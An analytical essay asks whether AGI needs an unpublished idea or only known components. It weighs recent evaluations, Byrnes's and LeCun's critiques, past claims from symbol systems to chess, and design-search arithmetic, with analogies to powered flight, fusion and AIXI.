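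Sutskever thinks some principle of machine learning would give models the second student's ability. He wants to build a system that can learn any job rather than one that already knows them all. He said he had ideas about the principle but couldn't discuss them, and his company had released no model at the time. Outsiders can test his description of the fault, but they can't judge whether known components could fix it, because he hasn't explained what the fix requires.

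Tests on obscure material are the best available evidence on his complaint, and models are getting better at them. Popular games are weaker evidence. Epoch found that models that could barely beat the card game Slay the Spire a few months earlier now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. But players have written a great deal about the game, so the models may have learned much of it in training.

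### Original, open-ended research

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge found a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, which had no existing proof to copy. This result counts against the claim that language models can find nothing beyond what experts already knew. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.

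These are still problems that somebody else chose and stated exactly, and software can check the answers. In most research, much of the work is deciding which question to ask, which result matters and when to give up on an approach, and no program can grade those decisions.

In July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis and colleagues, tested this with "shadow evaluations". They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing for each. The papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions. Two papers are a small sample, and AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* calls the findings tentative. It argues that if the findings hold up, AI will speed up narrow tasks with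 a measurable goal but will not cause explosive progress across AI research. Experiments in which models try to invent new training methods have also had disappointing results so far.

Epoch AI has tested a wider range of work by giving models tasks that its own staff do. In October, *Can AI automate Epoch?* found that frontier models handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed at the more open-ended parts. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that none of six newer models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

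This evidence counts against the claim that AGI has already arrived, at least if AGI means a system that can do nearly all intellectual work. It is limited as a general measure because one small organization set the tasks and applied its own standard. But other tests of office work also suggest that complete success is rare. The Decoder reports that in one of them, the older Claude Fable 5 did best and fully solved only 3% of the tasks.

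We can't tell from Epoch's results whether an idea is missing. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against Epoch's standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. If both companies use broadly similar methods, as most outsiders assume, the 17-point gap suggests that ordinary training choices strongly affect performance on this kind of work. Developers may still have room to improve those choices.

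However, the faults Epoch found are mostly in judgment, and nobody knows how to produce good judgment by training on tasks that software can check. Developers could train models on experts' grades of thousands of open-ended projects. Sutskever's complaint would look right if the models then improved only at the kinds of project they had practiced, but if they also improved at other kinds, known components would probably be enough.

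This ability matters more than the other two because an AI system that could do original research might find whatever else is missing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a scenario in which current architectures can't reach AGI and also can't invent the architectures that would. People would then have to come up with the new architecture themselves, though agents that can do all the engineering would let them test many more ideas.

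### A different kind of learning

Byrnes and LeCun think learning to predict text is the wrong foundation for AGI, whatever developers add to it. Their argument doesn't start from a list of failed tests.

Byrnes argues from the human brain that a fairly simple algorithm can master new fields from scratch, and that language models don't use it. In his view, the whole cortex runs roughly the same learning algorithm, which starts with random connections and learns to see, speak and do mathematics. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, which holds about 750 megabytes, so it can't be very complicated. The design also changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this brain invented farming, science and rockets without being shown how.

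The brain does prove that such learning is possible, but AGI might not need the brain's method, just as aircraft fly without feathers. Some of Byrnes's critics also doubt that the cortex is so different from a transformer, because it too seems to build a large predictive model of the world. One of them suspects that language models lack something closer to the brain's other regions, which help to control motivation and action. AGI might then be a language model with some additions. The history of invention also supports Byrnes less than it seems to, because modern humans existed for well over 200,000 years before anyone farmed, and since then nearly everyone has learned mostly from other people.

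His second argument is that language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them capable quickly but naturally limits them to what people already know. He adds that a model can't learn through imitation how to keep learning. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, played at random at first and improved because each round of games changed its weights. A model with frozen weights could learn to imitate AlphaZero's moves at any one stage. To imitate its whole course of improvement, including stages that were not in the training data, the model would have to carry out AlphaZero's training inside its own calculations, with far too little room to store what that training produces.

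The argument is convincing for a model that only imitates and whose weights never change. But developers also use reinforcement learning, which can reward solutions that no person has written down, and the mathematical results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the idea that models cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. Developers can also update the weights, though Tworek describes the remaining problem of how to do this efficiently and without damaging the model. The argument therefore supports the claim about continual learning more than a general claim that language models have reached a dead end.

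Byrnes guesses that brain-like AGI would run on about one gaming GPU and could even be trained on one. His guess is consistent with a common estimate of the computation in a human lifetime, which one of his critics puts at about 3 × 10²³ operations, the same as GPT-3's training. Spread over 30 years, that is about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which the fastest gaming GPUs can roughly manage at low precision. At that speed, training would take as long as a person takes to grow up, unless developers used more chips or found a shortcut. The same critic estimated that this much computing cost about $200,000 in 2025, so many organizations could afford to try the brain's algorithm if it were known. Byrnes's evidence is the brain itself, since nobody has yet shown a system that learns in the way he describes.

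LeCun has published a specific design. In 2022 he proposed the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. An ordinary video model might learn by predicting every pixel of the next frame, including the flutter of each leaf on a tree, which nobody can predict. In JEPA, one network turns the current scene *x* into a list of numbers *s*_x, another turns the next scene *y* into *s*_y, and a predictor *P* learns to get from one list to the other. Training reduces

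‖*P*(*s*_x) − *s*_y‖²

The system can thus omit the leaves from its lists and keep the position of the tree. But it could also give every scene the same list, which would make its predictions perfect but useless, so the designers need an extra rule to prevent that. To choose an action, the system predicts the list that each of several possible actions would lead to, then picks the action that brings it closest to its goal.

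Meta tested this in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which LeCun helped to develop. The model learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then use robot arms to pick up and put down objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data. This is impressive for so little robot data, but language models do a much wider range of work, and the result doesn't show that this form of prediction leads to general intelligence.

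If LeCun's design did turn out to be what AGI needs, forecasters who consider only language models would have the wrong list of architectures in step 1. Their claim about components in step 4 might still be accidentally right, because LeCun published the design's central idea in 2022.

### What 76% of researchers doubted

People who think an idea is missing often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The survey asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely." AAAI (2025), which published the results in its report on the future of AI research, interprets them as a sign of doubt about whether current machine learning paradigms are sufficient.

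That interpretation goes beyond the survey question. A respondent could doubt that scaling would work and still think that every necessary idea was known. Someone who expected more changes to the training recipe, like the one that produced reasoning models, might well have answered "unlikely," as might someone who expected developers to run out of data or electricity. Only respondents who expected AGI to need an idea that nobody had yet published contradicted step 4, and the survey didn't measure how many there were.

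Answers to its other questions suggest that many respondents had known methods in mind. According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, the vast majority also said that neural networks alone would not be enough. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Symbolic AI is older than deep learning. If these respondents are right, AGI will not be a pure transformer, but researchers have had some of its main components for decades.

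*From AGI to ASI* (2026) draws a similar distinction. It counts topics that large groups of researchers already pursue with frontier models as evolutions of the current paradigm, and predicts that AGI will need some of them. It reserves "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as completely new architectures or ways of optimizing a model, and describes these as nearly impossible to forecast. Someone who accepted this view could agree with both the 76% and step 4.

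The 76% may represent far fewer than the 475 people who took part, because respondents could choose which topics to answer. A little over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. Of all participants, 67% were mainly in academia, 19% were in corporate research and about 20% were students. Academics may be more independent than company researchers, but they also know less about unpublished work. All the participants answered before the reasoning models and mathematical results of 2026.

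*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) is more recent but doesn't update the figure. It analyzes answers from 4,260 AI researchers, collected in June and July 2024, and focuses on risks, benefits and responsibilities. It cites the AAAI survey for opinion on scaling.

A new survey could settle what the 76% meant by asking whether AGI will need an idea that nobody has published yet. It could then ask those who say yes which ability will need that idea and what result would change their minds.

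## How earlier claims that the main options were known turned out

Researchers have claimed before to know the main options for building an intelligent machine, and some of those claims are old enough to check. For each one, we can ask which options the researchers named, whether those included what later worked, and if so, how much weight they gave it.

People disagree about whether AGI exists, so "what worked" here means the approach that has come closest. That is currently large neural networks, mostly transformers, trained on text and then with reinforcement learning. If LeCun or Byrnes turns out to be right about a different paradigm, some of the scores below will change.

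### Two claims built on symbols

In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon proposed that a "physical symbol system" has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." This is a machine that stores symbols, combines them into expressions, and runs processes that create, change, copy and delete those expressions. An expression can stand for a thing, as "on(cup, shelf)" might stand for a cup on a shelf, or for a process that the machine then carries out, as a stored program does.

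"Necessary" meant that any generally intelligent system, including a person, would turn out, when analyzed, to be a symbol system. "Sufficient" meant that any large enough symbol system could become intelligent if organized the right way. A second hypothesis was that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search. They generate candidate solutions and modify them until one passes a test, using rules of thumb to choose what to try first.

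Much of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture resembles today's argument that the main options are known. They said it had become increasingly possible to assemble large intelligent systems from common components. Progress, they said, depended mainly on modest research budgets and the effort of building each new system, and they saw no limits yet. They counted the absence of specific rivals as evidence for their approach, because they considered the two alternatives they discussed, behaviorism and Gestalt psychology, too vague to compete. They did not mention neural networks in that discussion, although Frank Rosenblatt had demonstrated one, the perceptron, in 1958.

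Whether the physical symbol system hypothesis turned out to be right depends on what counts as a symbol. The encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system* reports David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau's objection that if any 0s and 1s count, hardly anyone could deny that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence. On that reading, language models confirm the hypothesis, but so would any other intelligent program. Newell and Simon meant something narrower, and the lists of numbers inside a transformer fit their definition badly. A defender could reply that a model in a harness reads text, writes programs and runs them, which fits the definition rather well. Even so, a researcher guided by the hypothesis would have written symbolic programs by hand, as much of the field did, rather than trained a network on text.

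In 2017, the year the transformer appeared, John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom proposed a "standard model of the mind." Each had helped to build a cognitive architecture, a program that models the fixed structure of human thought. They argued that three of these programs, ACT-R, Soar and Sigma, had converged on one structure. That structure has a short-term working memory, one long-term memory for facts and another for skills, and links to perception and movement. It selects one action at a time, in cycles of about 50 milliseconds.

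The three programs were not independent discoveries, since all three researchers had earned their doctorates at Carnegie Mellon, where Newell and Simon taught, and Newell had worked on Soar himself. In *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, Bello and Bringsjord questioned the standard of evidence behind the claim of convergence. *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) warned that a premature model could shut out promising approaches, and noted that researchers had not agreed on how much detail to use when listing a mind's parts.

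Rosenbloom, Lebiere and Laird, who originated the model, did not see language models as a serious alternative to it even after these could hold a conversation. Their paper *Cross-pollination among neuroscience, psychology and AI research* described AIs that write fluent text as specialized systems for narrow tasks that need massive amounts of training. They were right about the training, but the claim that such systems are narrow is hard to defend now that a single AI model can write software, play unfamiliar games and help to prove theorems.

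The standard model deserves some credit, though. It described humanlike minds and did not rule out other kinds. Agent harnesses now contain several of its parts, including a limited working memory, stored notes, a library of skills and a loop that picks the next action. The standard model missed the architecture that worked, but it did include learning during ordinary activity. Today's systems have great difficulty with this continual learning and may still lack it.

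### Chess, where the list was right

Claude Shannon described the main design for a chess program in 1950. The program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches with a formula, and picks the move that leaves it best off against the opponent's strongest play. By 1975, according to Newell and Simon, such programs had gone from merely playing legal moves to competing with serious amateurs. On May 11, 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match described in the Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines*. Deep Blue still relied on search and a scoring formula.

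It took so long because chess has so many possible sequences of moves. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead ten moves (five by each side) means checking 35¹⁰, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁵, sequences. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, so it would have needed about 160 days. But researchers had known a shortcut, alpha-beta pruning, since around 1960. Once the program finds one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative, it can ignore the other replies to that move. If it always examines the best moves first, it has to check only about 2 × 35⁵, or 105 million, sequences, which would have taken Deep Blue about half a second.

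A forecaster who said in 1960 that chess needed no further major idea would have been right. But Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be champion within ten years was wrong. Newell and Simon also misplaced the emphasis when they held that intelligence, for a system with limited resources, means choosing wisely what to try next. Deep Blue had a good deal of chess knowledge, but its strength came largely from examining an enormous number of positions.

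The success was also narrower than people had hoped. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of past AI forecasts quotes a history of the field in which young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that the essence of great chess was the core of human intellect. Deep Blue could only play chess. The list of options was complete for chess, which has exact rules and an exact test of success, but it fell far short for general intelligence.

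### When neural networks were on the list

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: participants in two sets of conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and 100 of the most-cited AI researchers. They invited 549 people, and 170 responded. One survey question was which approaches might contribute most to machines that do most human jobs as well as a typical person, and respondents could pick any number of 17 answers (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*).

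| Answer | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| The study of the mind (cognitive science) | 47.9% |
| Architectures that combine several mental abilities | 42.0% |
| Algorithms found by studying the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Systems with a body | 34.9% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
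| Bayesian nets (diagrams of probabilities) | 2.6% |

(The other seven answers ranged from 4.1% to 29.0%.)

A combination of the fourth, fifth and sixth answers worked. The published shares don't show how many people picked all three. If the choices were independent, about 5% did (0.396 × 0.373 × 0.355), but the true share could be anywhere from zero to 35.5%.

The average respondent picked 4.7 of the 17 answers. Experts favored the right approach, but neural networks still received only 8.4% of all picks, 1.4 times the 5.9% that an equal split would have given them. The first group answered in November 2012, weeks after the neural network AlexNet had won a major image recognition contest, so many respondents had probably not yet taken the best new evidence into account.

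The third of respondents who expected something from completely unknown methods can also claim to have been right about the architecture, since the transformer did not exist yet, while those who picked neural networks were right about the paradigm. Müller and Bostrom gave the list little importance. They called it an eclectic mix and used it partly to make people think about what was involved before asking them to predict dates.

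John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence, had not ruled out neural networks either. In slides for a talk, McCarthy (2004) said human-level AI would not come from more of the same, such as computers 1,000 times faster, more facts in the hand-written database Cyc, or bigger neural nets. He thought fundamental new ideas were most likely necessary. But he wrote that approaches imitating biology, such as neural nets, "should work eventually" if they became more general. He preferred logic, which he called the most awkward approach except for all the others people had tried.

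Making networks bigger did account for most of the later progress, but the designs were newer than those of 2004. LSTMs, which researchers already had, fall further behind transformers as both grow. So McCarthy was right that enlarging existing designs would not be enough, but he was probably too pessimistic about how much size would help once better designs came along.

McCarthy was more specific about Go. He thought Go programs trailed chess programs because researchers had hardly begun to analyze a position as separate parts and then combine the results. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players, using tree search and neural networks that build up their view of the board from small regions. The networks learned to do this from games, without anyone writing the analysis in logic. McCarthy had roughly identified the missing ability but expected it to come from a different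 method.

### Counting the missing ideas

Some people have tried to estimate how many ideas are missing. In 1978, McCarthy said AI would take five Faradays, two Maxwells, 1.7 Einsteins and three-tenths of the Manhattan Project's budget, according to Guillén Torres's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*. He was presumably joking. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, roughly $30 billion today, and the leading AI companies have long since spent more than three-tenths of that, but nobody can say how many of the scientific breakthroughs have been made.

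John Carmack, the programmer behind the games Doom and Quake, made a similar estimate in earnest in 2023, after founding the AGI startup Keen Technologies. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, he said that AGI felt about half a dozen insights away and that its code would take a few tens of thousands of lines, which one person could write. He gave a 60% chance of "clear signs of life" by 2030, meaning a system that most people recognize as intelligent and conscious, and a 95% chance by 2050. He thought the tools of deep learning would almost certainly lead to AGI, but he also said that nobody could yet see the whole path and that the field might be looking in the wrong place.

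Carmack's argument about code starts, like Byrnes's, from the small size of the human genome. He attributes about 40 megabytes of it to the brain, which is about a million lines of code at 40 characters a line. His figure of 30,000 lines therefore requires the essential part to fit in 3% of that space. He says that DNA is not tightly coded, which may close the gap, but he gives no figure. The core code of today's models is short, as he said of GPT-3, but a short program can still be very hard to find.

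Carmack's estimate of half a dozen missing insights is harder to judge, because he didn't list them. Reasoning models have appeared since, and McGrew counts reasoning as one of three fundamental concepts behind AGI, but nobody can tell whether it was one of the insights Carmack meant. His estimate also doesn't support step 4 of the argument, since the missing insights could well include a major idea.

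Work at Carmack's own company has not settled whether he was right. In his talk *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (Amii, 2025), he was still working on fundamental unsolved problems, with a robot that played a real Atari console through a camera and a mechanical joystick. In July 2026 Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, left Keen to start Oak Lab. According to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026), he called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed fundamentally new ideas. Sutton wants an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. His criticism counts more against Carmack's confidence in the tools of deep learning than against Carmack's estimate of how many ideas are needed, since Sutton did not give a number.

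Carmack had learned the field from about 40 papers that Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, recommended as 90% of what mattered at the time. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever now regards 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects another age of research from 2026. Even if the list covered nearly everything that mattered then, it could not include ideas that had yet to be discovered.

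### The scores

| Claim | Options named | What later worked | On the list? | Weight it had |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symbol system hypothesis, 1975 | Symbol systems that use heuristic search | Neural networks trained on text | Only on the broadest reading of "symbol" | None on a narrower reading |
| Chess by look-ahead search, from 1950 | Search, selective or exhaustive, with a scoring formula | Mostly brute-force search on special chips | Yes | Less than selective search |
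| Talk on human-level AI, 2004 | Logic, neural nets, genetic algorithms | Much larger neural nets with a new architecture | Yes, as a paradigm | Less than logic |
| Expert survey, 2012–13 | 17 answers, including unknown methods | Neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets together | Yes, as separate answers | 8.4% of picks for neural networks |
| Standard model of the mind, 2017 | One structure of memories and a cycle of actions | Transformers, later inside harnesses | Parts of the harness only | None for the transformer |
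| Half a dozen insights, 2023 | Deep learning plus insights not named | Not yet known | Impossible to score | None stated |

In three of the six cases the right option was on the list, but the list would have been a poor guide to what to build. Someone who tried the survey's answers in order of popularity would have reached neural networks fourth. Chess programmers had the right method decades before they had the hardware for it, and neural networks in 2004 lacked the data, computing power and architecture that later made them work well.

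A forecaster who says that the main options are known should therefore give a probability for each one, and for "none of these." It would also help to explain why each option doesn't work yet. An option that lacks only computing power may just need time and money, as computer chess did, but one that fails for unknown reasons may still need a discovery.

### How much this should lower confidence

Only three of the six cases have both a claim that the essentials were known and an outcome we can score: the symbol system hypothesis, chess and the standard model. Of these, only chess succeeded. If we start with no view about how often such claims succeed, the standard rule gives an estimated success rate of (1 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 40%. But the 80% range is about 14% to 68%, so we can learn very little from three cases.

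Even that range is too narrow, because the cases were chosen with hindsight. The symbol system hypothesis is famous partly because the field later moved on from it, and chess is included because a record of only failures would be unfair. The cases also overlap, since Newell or Simon had a part in the background of all three. A better record would use a selection rule fixed in advance, such as taking every Turing Award lecture on AI, and someone who doesn't know the outcomes would write down the claims.

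A review of earlier claims should also assess the people who doubted them, and McCarthy's 2004 answer suggests that their record would be mixed too. Claims that the main options were known may not have been common. Müller and Bostrom report that in a vote at a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, only 5 of 89 people said we already understood the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought.

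Another reason not to treat past failures as a refutation is that we should expect a run of them whether or not today's claim is true. If AGI arrives, every earlier claim that its main ideas were known will have been premature, except perhaps the last few.

We can use the record of earlier claims to judge how much we learn when experts say the main ideas are known. Suppose we begin with even odds that they are known, and that experts would say so 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Hearing them say so raises the probability to 80%. If they would say so 60% of the time even when it was false, the probability rises only to 57%. Capable people in this field have been confident and wrong, so the first pair of figures would be too generous.

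The same discount applies to expert agreement, the lack of visible rivals and steady progress on separate tasks, because Newell and Simon could cite something like each of these in 1975. A single system that writes software, holds a conversation and helps prove theorems is evidence they did not have, and the record of earlier claims gives little reason to discount it.

Someone whose confidence comes mainly from expert agreement could reasonably cut their odds by a third to a half, which would lower a probability of 70% to between 54% and 61%. The size of this cut is a matter of judgment. Someone who reached 70% by testing what current systems can do, and by checking which abilities the known components can supply, should lower it much less.

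## The difference between a known design space and a finished design

A correct description of an architecture can still fall far short of a finished design. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, 2026) defines an agent's architecture as its modules and the permitted connections between them, and leaves out the algorithms inside the modules.

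According to step 3 of the argument for AGI, once researchers know the components, they only have to combine, scale and tune them. That could take a year of routine work or several decades of research, and we can't tell which from the list of components.

### What a list of components leaves out

A list of the main options leaves out their settings. An optimizer, for example, needs a learning rate and several other numbers, and a new optimizer looks better than it is if its inventors tune it more carefully than the old one. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen and Hall, 2025) compared ten optimizers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each one thoroughly. Researchers had claimed that alternatives to AdamW, the usual choice, made training 1.4 to 2 times as fast. The fastest alternatives, including Muon, were 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW for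 the smallest models and 1.1 times as fast for the largest.

Components also affect each other. In the language model Motif 3, the choice of optimizer caused a problem in the attention layers, and a way of saving memory made it harder to fix. The model's technical report, *Motif 3* (2026), describes how attention scores kept growing when the developers trained with the Muon optimizer. Attention turns scores into weights by exponentiation, so a word that scores 10 points more than another gets about 22,000 times its weight. The developers controlled the growth with QK-Clip, a method from Moonshot's work on Kimi K2. After each update, QK-Clip finds every attention head whose largest score exceeds a threshold and shrinks its query and key weights. If the largest score is 400 and the threshold is 100, halving both the queries and the keys brings the score back to 100. But some heads in Motif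 3 share keys to save memory, so shrinking the keys for one head changes the scores of the others. The developers had to allow for this when they divided the correction between queries and keys.

Some faults appear only in large models. MiniMax reports in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that its small hybrid models matched full attention on the usual benchmarks, but at larger scale the hybrid had "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks," which require linking several facts. The company went back to full attention for M2.

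VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* calls MiniMax's evidence for full attention definitive, but Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, finds it more mixed. In one comparison, full attention and a sliding-window hybrid both scored 99 on two tasks with 32,000 tokens. On one task with 128,000 tokens, full attention scored 90 and the hybrid 72, but the hybrid did better on some other tests, including two agent tests. MiniMax has since moved to sparse attention, its third approach in about a year and a half.

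The last thing missing is practical skill. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) observes that published research reports what worked and omits "the 2 a.m. dataloader debugging sessions." In one of its own examples, summarized in *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a model with 3 billion parameters was doing worse than its developers expected after a trillion tokens of training. They had split each layer across several chips, and a bug gave every chip the same random seed when each should have had its own. They had to restart the run. At six operations per parameter per token, the abandoned run had used about 1.8 × 10²² operations, roughly 6% of what GPT-3 took to train. The architecture was fine, and the training software kept running normally. The developers caught the mistake only because they knew how well such a model should be doing by then.

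### The arithmetic of search

Suppose a design has twelve components, each with four variants. That gives 4¹², or 16,777,216, possible designs. Testing them all on one machine, at an hour per test, would take about 1,900 years.

Developers avoid most of this work by starting with one complete design and changing one component at a time. Each of the twelve components has three alternatives, so this takes 36 tests, plus one of the original design. If each component's effect doesn't depend on the others, those 37 tests are enough to find the best of all 16.8 million designs.

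Interactions break that condition. A developer who tried Muon alone might reject it because the attention scores grew too large. Another who tried QK-Clip alone, with an optimizer that kept the scores small, might reject it because it did nothing. Together they work well. To catch every such pair, the developer has to test combinations of two changes. There are 66 pairs of components and 9 combinations of alternatives for each pair, so this adds 594 tests, for a total of 631. Combinations of three changes add another 5,940. Interactions can have large effects. Separate tests of the parts that distinguish an LSTM from a modern transformer implied a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

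Small models make testing practical because a model with a hundredth of the parameters, trained on a hundredth of the text, needs only a ten-thousandth of the compute. But if designs rank differently at full size, the developer has to run the tests on full-size models. The 631 tests would then take as much compute as 6.31 million tests on small models, more than a third of the compute needed to test all 16.8 million designs on small models.

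Liu, An and colleagues (2026) show in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* that rankings can change in this way. They trained four kinds of recurrent memory at two sizes, with matched compute at each size. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Design | Common sense, 150 million parameters | Common sense, 1.3 billion | Retrieval, 150 million parameters | Retrieval, 1.3 billion |
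| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDN (Gated DeltaNet) | 42.9 | 53.7 | 16.9 | 55.0 |
| KDA (Kimi Delta Attention) | 41.9 | 53.9 | 22.0 | 59.1 |
| GDN2 (Gated DeltaNet-2) | 43.6 | 52.7 | 25.8 | 66.9 |
| CFDN (Context-First DeltaNet) | 43.3 | 54.5 | 29.8 | 67.3 |

GDN2 was the best of the four on common-sense questions at the small size and the worst at the large one. The gaps were under two points, so luck may explain part of the change. On retrieval (finding a fact planted in a long text), the ranking was the same at both sizes. Small tests are therefore a good guide to only some abilities, and a developer may not know in advance which ones.

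These calculations may overstate the difficulty of the search, because a developer needs only a design that is good enough. If one design in a thousand were good enough, about 16,800 of the 16.8 million would do, and a developer who tried them at random would find one after about 1,000 tests on average. Designs close to the transformer mostly perform about equally well at predicting text, so the share of adequate designs for that purpose must be high. Nobody knows the share for AGI, and it is zero if the list lacks a component that AGI needs.

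### Powered flight, fusion and AIXI

In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley engraved a silver disc with the basic layout of the airplane: a fixed wing for lift, a tail for steering, and a separate device for thrust. Many earlier inventors had wanted flapping wings to provide both lift and thrust. In his paper *On Aerial Navigation* (1809–10), Cayley reduced the problem of flight to making "a surface support a given weight" by applying power to the resistance of air. The Wright brothers made the first powered airplane flights in 1903, more than a century after Cayley engraved the disc.

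Cayley had no engine that was light enough, but much else was missing too. Engineers calculated lift as

*L* = *k* · *S* · *V*² · *C*

where *S* is the area of the wing, *V* is its speed through the air and *C* depends on its shape and angle. The usual value of the constant *k* was 0.005 (for pounds, square feet and miles per hour). The Wrights' measurements put it at about 0.0033, so the standard calculation promised about 50% too much lift. They also found that parts interacted. Twisting the wings to bank the machine swung its nose the wrong way, and they fixed this by linking the twist to a movable rudder.

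Success with a small model also didn't guarantee success at full size. Samuel Langley's unmanned steam-powered model flew about a kilometer in 1896, but his full-size machine crashed at launch twice in late 1903, even though its 52-horsepower engine was far more powerful than the Wrights' 12-horsepower one. Someone also had to know how to fly, which the Wrights learned by making hundreds of glides.

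In September 1901, Wilbur Wright told an audience of engineers in Chicago that people already knew how to build wings and engines, and that the remaining problem was to balance and steer. He had identified the most important gap. Yet he later recalled telling his brother that same year that people would not fly for fifty years. That winter the brothers tested roughly 200 small wings in a wind tunnel, and in 1902 they flew a glider that they could steer and that lifted about as much as they had calculated. An observer with those results could have said that a finished design was near, but hardly anyone outside their small circle had them.

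With fusion power, observers could measure the distance that remained. The two leading designs, the tokamak and the stellarator, date from the early 1950s. Both use magnetic fields to hold a ring of plasma (a gas so hot that its atoms have come apart) while nuclei fuse and release energy. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how well a reactor would have to do this. In a later form of his rule, a plasma of deuterium and tritium, two kinds of hydrogen, keeps itself hot when

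*n* · *T* · τ ≥ about 3 × 10²¹

Here *n* is the number of nuclei per cubic meter, *T* is the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (one kiloelectronvolt is about 12 million degrees Celsius), and τ is the time in seconds that the plasma holds its heat. With 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic meter at 15 kiloelectronvolts, τ has to be about two seconds.

Also in 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted controlled fusion energy within two decades. He and others did not know that turbulence makes real plasmas lose heat much faster than early theory predicted. For decades nobody could calculate τ for a new machine from first principles, so engineers fitted formulas to existing machines and extrapolated, much as AI developers do with scaling laws. In 1982 a German team unexpectedly found that a plasma can switch into a state in which it holds its heat about twice as long. ITER, the large international reactor under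 construction in France, depends on this state, which nobody in the 1950s could have listed as a component.

Between the late 1960s and the 1990s, the best tokamaks raised Lawson's product more than a thousandfold. In 1997 the European machine JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. The next step needed a much larger and more expensive machine, and progress slowed. So an observer could have known how much further Lawson's product had to rise without being able to say how many years that would take. AGI forecasters don't even have an agreed measure like Lawson's product.

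AIXI has the opposite problem, because its specification is complete but nobody can build it. Marcus Hutter published it in 2000 as a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so simpler explanations count for more. If only three programs fitted, with lengths of 10, 11 and 13 bits, their weights would be in the ratio 8:4:1, giving them probabilities of about 62%, 31% and 8%. AIXI then chooses the action that leads to the most reward on average across these programs, assuming it will also choose well later.

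The real calculation covers infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing any output, and no general method can identify all of these. Hutter also defined a version that considers only programs up to a length *l* and runs each for at most *t* steps. This version takes about *t* · 2^*l* steps to choose each action. For programs of 1,000 bits (only 125 characters of text), 2^*l* is about 10³⁰¹. Even the full definition leaves open the programming language in which AIXI measures program length. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that a bad choice of language can make AIXI behave badly forever, for instance by never exploring.

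An observer in 2000 could therefore have proved that no one would ever build AIXI exactly. The proof does not cover useful approximations. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues published an approximation that learned small games, including a simplified Pac-Man. The systems that have since come closest to AGI are language models, whose designs did not come from AIXI.

### What automated search has found

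If the remaining work is only to combine and tune known parts, AI systems should be able to do a lot of it. Several groups have tried this on linear attention, the family of recurrent memories in the table above.

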